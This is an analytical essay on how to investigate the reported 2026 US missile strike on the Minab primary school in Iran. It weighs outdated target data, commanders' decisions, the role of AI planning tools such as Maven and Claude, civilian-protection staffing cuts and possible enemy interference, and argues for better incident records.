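A force that reviews only its own errors may miss a fault that appears once in each of ten forces using the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways for companies to pool what they know. Governments would require disclosure of severe AI incidents and run a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. Insurers could demand a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Insurers have less influence over armed forces, because governments usually cover their own losses.

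The model for the anonymous database is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If they report promptly, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. It helps that NASA is not the regulator, and a military version would need a similarly neutral host that the armed services trusted with secrets.

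Voluntary reports are a good way to find new kinds of failure but a poor way to measure how common they are. If reports rise from 40 to 80 in a year, the system may be failing twice as often, or operators may be reporting twice as large a share of its failures. The reports may also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, health care and industry, where formal systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses. Public AI databases mostly depend on news stories, which rarely include system logs.

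A shared database also needs an office responsible for running it. In a June 2011 instruction, the Department of Defense told its Joint Forces Command to maintain a joint database of the causes of friendly fire. The command closed that August. The 2019 revision of the instruction still assigned the database to that command, though another office may have taken over the work.

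## The Minab school strike under each view

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were calling parents to collect their children. The US military was using AI to plan strikes on a scale it had not tried before, so people soon asked whether software had chosen the school as a target. Nine months later, the Pentagon had not published an answer.

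### The school and the old record

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cites satellite images showing a wall separating the building from the base by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had a website.

American target planners apparently did not know any of this. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets and assigns responsibility for keeping each entry current. The DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, was probably responsible for this entry. A US official quoted in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* said one analyst had identified the building as a school as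 early as seven years before, but the information had not reached the people who develop targets.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst noted the change in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The core of the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

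The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, but pictures from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Either someone looked at adequate pictures and missed the changes, or nobody looked because the entry already described a military site. Newer pictures would have helped little in either case.

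Most of the dead were children, but the totals differ. Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies that day and warned that the count was probably too low. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials for more than 175 dead. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Airwars has probably made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name (123 children and 34 adults) and puts the total at no more than 168. If that is right, the state media figure of 168 children is too high, and 168 is close to the total for children and adults together.

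American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone had to check each target, because planners had been building the lists long before the war. But they added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before it began, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

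### How the explanation changed

The first question was who had carried out the strike. Reuters reported on 5 March that investigators in an initial US military inquiry thought American forces were probably responsible. But when Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation on 7 March, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the strike, and President Trump was blaming Iran. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the US military had used outdated targeting data.

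Suspicion of AI grew over the same days. The Washington Post reported that the US military was running the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir planning platform that grew out of Project Maven, and that Anthropic's Claude partly powered the system. Anthropic and the Pentagon had just clashed publicly over limits on Claude's use, which drew more attention to the model. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI.

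A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the opposite. Former military officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the compound was a fixed target on a list people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school. Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong. The sources made a good case that the site came from an old list, but much of their account describes how the military normally chooses targets. They did not know whether anyone had run the usual software comparison of old and new images for this site.

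The reports in July were mostly about delay. The Pentagon had given the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who reportedly submitted a version in April, and CENTCOM had held it since. Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the last stage of the standard post-strike review, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation replaced that stage and that agencies with a role in the strike should not conduct it. The official had a point, since the DIA may have been responsible for the outdated entry. But CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what its investigators had learned from interviews, while other officers went on choosing targets in Iran.

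In October, *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026) described a reported plan by officials to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not confirmed the plan. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased, and that media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

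| Claim | Basis | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school, walled off from the base | Satellite images, the school's website | Yes |
| An American missile hit it | Video of a Tomahawk missile, unnamed US officials | Mostly |
| A 2019 note never reached the target database | Unnamed sources, in two news reports | No |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | No |
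| People relied too much on AI | Media reports that O'Connor summarizes | No |

The last claim has the least evidence. The accounts from the Associated Press, Reuters and CNN describe old intelligence or ignored warnings in some detail, but none describes a particular output from Maven or Claude that misled anyone. "Over-reliance" could mean that a model gave a wrong answer and people accepted it, or that commanders assumed the software had checked something it had not.

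These changes are a problem for public databases of AI incidents, which mostly depend on news stories. An editor writing an entry in the second week of March could reasonably have named Maven and Claude as possible causes. A week later, an editor could have left the strike out as a human error, and in late November an editor could have listed AI as a possible cause again. A label such as "AI-caused" would have been premature on all three dates. Editors could avoid this by recording whether the software's role is alleged, reported or officially found, with the date, and updating the entry when that changes. Otherwise, researchers who count entries may be relying on editors' first impressions.

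### The commanders who went ahead

The best public evidence for blaming the people who decided comes from Cohen. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

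If this is accurate, the commanders had a better chance of avoiding the mistake than the captain of the Vincennes, who had less than four minutes to decide and thought an aircraft was attacking the ship. Commanders might have had good reasons to hit the naval base on the first day, but because buildings don't move, they could have left out one doubtful building until somebody had checked it.

How much a warning revealed depends on how many targets carried one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 1,000 targets had become civilian sites. If 20 targets carried a warning, including all five, then one warning in four marked a civilian site, and ignoring them would be very hard to defend. If 400 carried a warning, again including all five, only one warning in 80 marked a civilian site. A commander could then say that the warning revealed little about this building. But someone who approved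 all 400 would still have accepted about five wrongful strikes without knowing which buildings they would hit.

Investigators would therefore need to know what the warnings said, who saw them, how many targets carried one, and whether anyone asked for target vetting. Vetting is a check on the intelligence behind a target, and American doctrine treats it as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had updated vetting. CENTCOM's interviews could probably settle whether anyone asked for it.

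Old data would be a weaker excuse for commanders who had received a warning about it. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike, as the reported findings describe it, was unlawful and more than "a blameless mistake". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) stresses that nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully. Both can be right, because an armed force can fail in its duty to verify a target even if no single officer committed a crime. Crootof wants a way to compensate the victims of such accidents, because neither domestic nor international law guarantees them anything.

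### What Maven did

A forensic investigator would first ask what part the software played in targeting the school, and the public accounts disagree. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates for this strike from old DIA data. Both accounts could be true if officers prepared some targets and Maven prepared others.

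Descriptions of Claude's part also vary. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarized documents for Maven. The Washington Institute calls it an additional reasoning layer, which is too vague to establish what it did. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck that day, but the targets Claude suggested may not be the ones that were struck, and they may not have included the school.

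Records of this one target would be much more useful than a general description of the platform.

| What the software may have done | What the records would show | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed a target that planners had listed years before | An old entry and no new recommendation | People failed to update the entry |
| Proposed the site on the strength of the old entry | A recommendation with no other support | An integration fault, because newer information never reached the model |
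| Proposed the site despite newer evidence of a school | Recent images or documents among the inputs | A model error |
| Warned that the site had changed | An alert that somebody dismissed | An operator error |
| Did nothing to check the site | No request for a check | An organizational cause, if nobody had made the check routine |

On the public evidence, the first, second and fifth rows seem the most likely, and more than one could apply. No published account describes a model that had current evidence of the school and misread it. The lack of such an account is only weak evidence against a model error, because the people who could have seen an error are not allowed to discuss it.

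Investigators would also have to find out which models ran that day. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the Trump administration acknowledged in court that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. This does not connect Grok to Minab, but nobody should assume Claude was the only language model involved. By March, the administration was replacing Claude in its networks. Investigators will not be able to properly reproduce what the model did on 28 February unless someone saved the version that ran that day, its instructions and the documents it could search.

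With those records, a controlled replay would be fairly simple. Investigators could restore the target file as it stood on 27 February and see what Maven recommended. They could then repeat the test with the 2019 note added, and separately with current satellite images. If Maven still proposed the school with the note included, connecting the two databases would not have been enough.

### Whether a person would have made the same mistake

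The main argument for clearing the AI is that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake. Albergotti comes close to this argument, observing that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. If it was, the school would have been on the list even without Maven, and the software would fail the but-for test.

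This is a good argument against the claim that AI invented the target. But if the database would have misled any reader, the reviewers and commanders are no more to blame than the software, and the only people left to blame are those who should have updated the entry.

It also assumes that the database showed no sign of a problem. If Cohen's sources are right, the database contained warnings that the intelligence was old, so a careful person using it might have stopped to check. A careful person would also have used other sources. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings.

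Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can read far more than a human team and compare satellite images closely. That is plausible, and investigators could test the software on files for 100 former military sites that are now schools, clinics or homes, mixed with files for real bases, and count how many of the converted sites it identifies. If it found most of them, investigators could turn from whether AI caused the mistake at Minab to why nobody had used AI to look for such mistakes.

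Such a check need not have slowed the war much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 1,000 targets are now civilian, and that the software catches four of them but also wrongly flags 50 military sites. Analysts would then have 54 files to examine instead of 1,000. At two hours each, that is 108 hours of work, which 14 people could finish in a day. The fifth civilian site would stay on the target list. The software would have to be far less accurate than this before the check became too slow to be practical.

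The argument would change if the military had trusted Maven to check whether its records were current, but there is no good public evidence that it did. Albergotti says human reviewers looked at targets in the last day or two before a strike and sent anything odd for a closer comparison by computer vision. On that account, the software examined only targets that a person had already found odd. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps might help in future, which suggests that no such check was routine in February.

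Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". The most likely explanation is therefore that no software was designed to catch this mistake. That would mean the model did not produce a wrong output, but it would not excuse the officials who bought software to find targets faster without also requiring it to detect errors. Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but they could have done so and still missed an old record if nobody had programmed them to detect one.

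Commanders may still have believed that Maven had checked. This would be a kind of automation bias, and the evidence for it would be more in interviews and training materials than in the model. Crootof warns about the same danger and cites the Vincennes as an example. A crew member labelled the airliner a fighter, though Crootof attributes the label to Aegis, so the case does not show people deferring to a machine's mistake.

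Software can also add to the harm by letting a staff prepare more targets, even if it makes no more mistakes per target than people do. If one entry in 200 is out of date in this way, a staff that can prepare 100 targets for the first day has about a 39 percent chance of hitting at least one civilian site, while one that can prepare 1,000 would expect to hit about five. Lewis similarly said that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up their errors.

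For Minab, the school's rank on the target list could settle this. A slower force would still have struck the school that day if it was the 50th most important target, but if it was the 900th, the force might not have reached it until after an analyst had another chance to look, or after parents had taken their children home. Maven reportedly ranked its targets, so its records may show the school's rank.

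### Databases, vetting and the civilian-protection cuts

People who look for causes in the organization have the most evidence to draw on. The handling of the 2019 note was a clear integration fault, since one analyst did the job properly but the result stayed in the wrong place. The fault probably mattered, because military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. The US official who defended the delay told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers.

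Some of those failures were already known. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database. In Syria in the middle of the last decade, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 those posts were hard to fill. But he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, so these long-term problems do not excuse what happened in the last few weeks.

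The most disputed organizational cause is that, after Hegseth took over in 2025, the Pentagon dismantled most of its program to reduce civilian harm. The program began with a plan adopted in 2022 and eventually had about 200 people assigned to it, some 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and others in the regional commands. ProPublica reports that about 90 percent of the mission is gone and that CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

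Former staff say they would have started mapping where Iranian civilians lived and worked as soon as planning for a war began, months before the first strike. They would also have checked the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on assessing harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its effort to update that list.

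There are reasons to be cautious about this. Bryant lost a job in the cuts and has become a prominent critic of the administration. Bryant also says the list was already known to be out of date while the office was still working. The analyst's note had been there, unused, since 2019, throughout the civilian-protection programme, whose staff did not find it. So the false entry predated the cuts, which at most removed people who might have caught it.

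That could still have made a large difference. Suppose one person can check ten sites in a working day. A team of ten could check 1,000 targets in ten working days, while one person would need 100 days, or about five months. The Minab building would have been one of the easier cases, since the school had a website and had been marked on maps since at least 2013. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war already protect civilians and that more oversight could make commanders slower to act. But these laws require commanders to verify targets without providing the staff to do it.

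To treat the cuts as a cause, investigators would need records showing how many sites the old team reviewed in a month, how often it found a mistake, and whether it had started on southern Iran when the cuts came. They should also ask whether the one remaining adviser, or any of those hired back, ever saw the Minab file. If the old team had never reviewed lists of fixed targets in Iran, the cuts would be a bad decision with little bearing on this strike. If it had caught similar errors elsewhere, they would be a probable cause. Crootof writes that the dead schoolgirls "paid the price" for the scrapped policies, which may be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

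### Whether an enemy interfered

Claims of hostile interference at Minab have mostly concerned the missile. Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk itself, and in July that images of missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". Iran controlled the site and had a strong motive to display American debris, so the fragments alone would be weak evidence. But eight munitions experts who reviewed a video of the attack for the Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. American officials have also told several news organizations, against their own government's interest, that US forces were probably responsible.

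Trump has also said that nobody will ever be able to say what happened. That is hard to believe about the missile, because somebody has to give a Tomahawk its target, and American records should show whether one was aimed at this building.

Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools, and CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. If Iran put children next to a base to protect it, that would be a serious wrong, but it would not explain the mistake. A school can deter an attack only if the attacker knows about it, and the American target developers reportedly did not know the school was there.

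An enemy could have altered the target database, so investigators should check the entry's change log for who last changed it and when. If nobody had changed it since before the wall went up, there would be no need to suppose an intruder. If someone had changed it shortly before the war, investigators would have to find out who and why, and whether the information came from Israel, which supplied many locations for the two countries' target lists. Nothing published so far points to tampering, and neglect is enough to explain an old entry. Interference therefore looks very unlikely, but outsiders can be only moderately confident of this until someone independent has seen the log.
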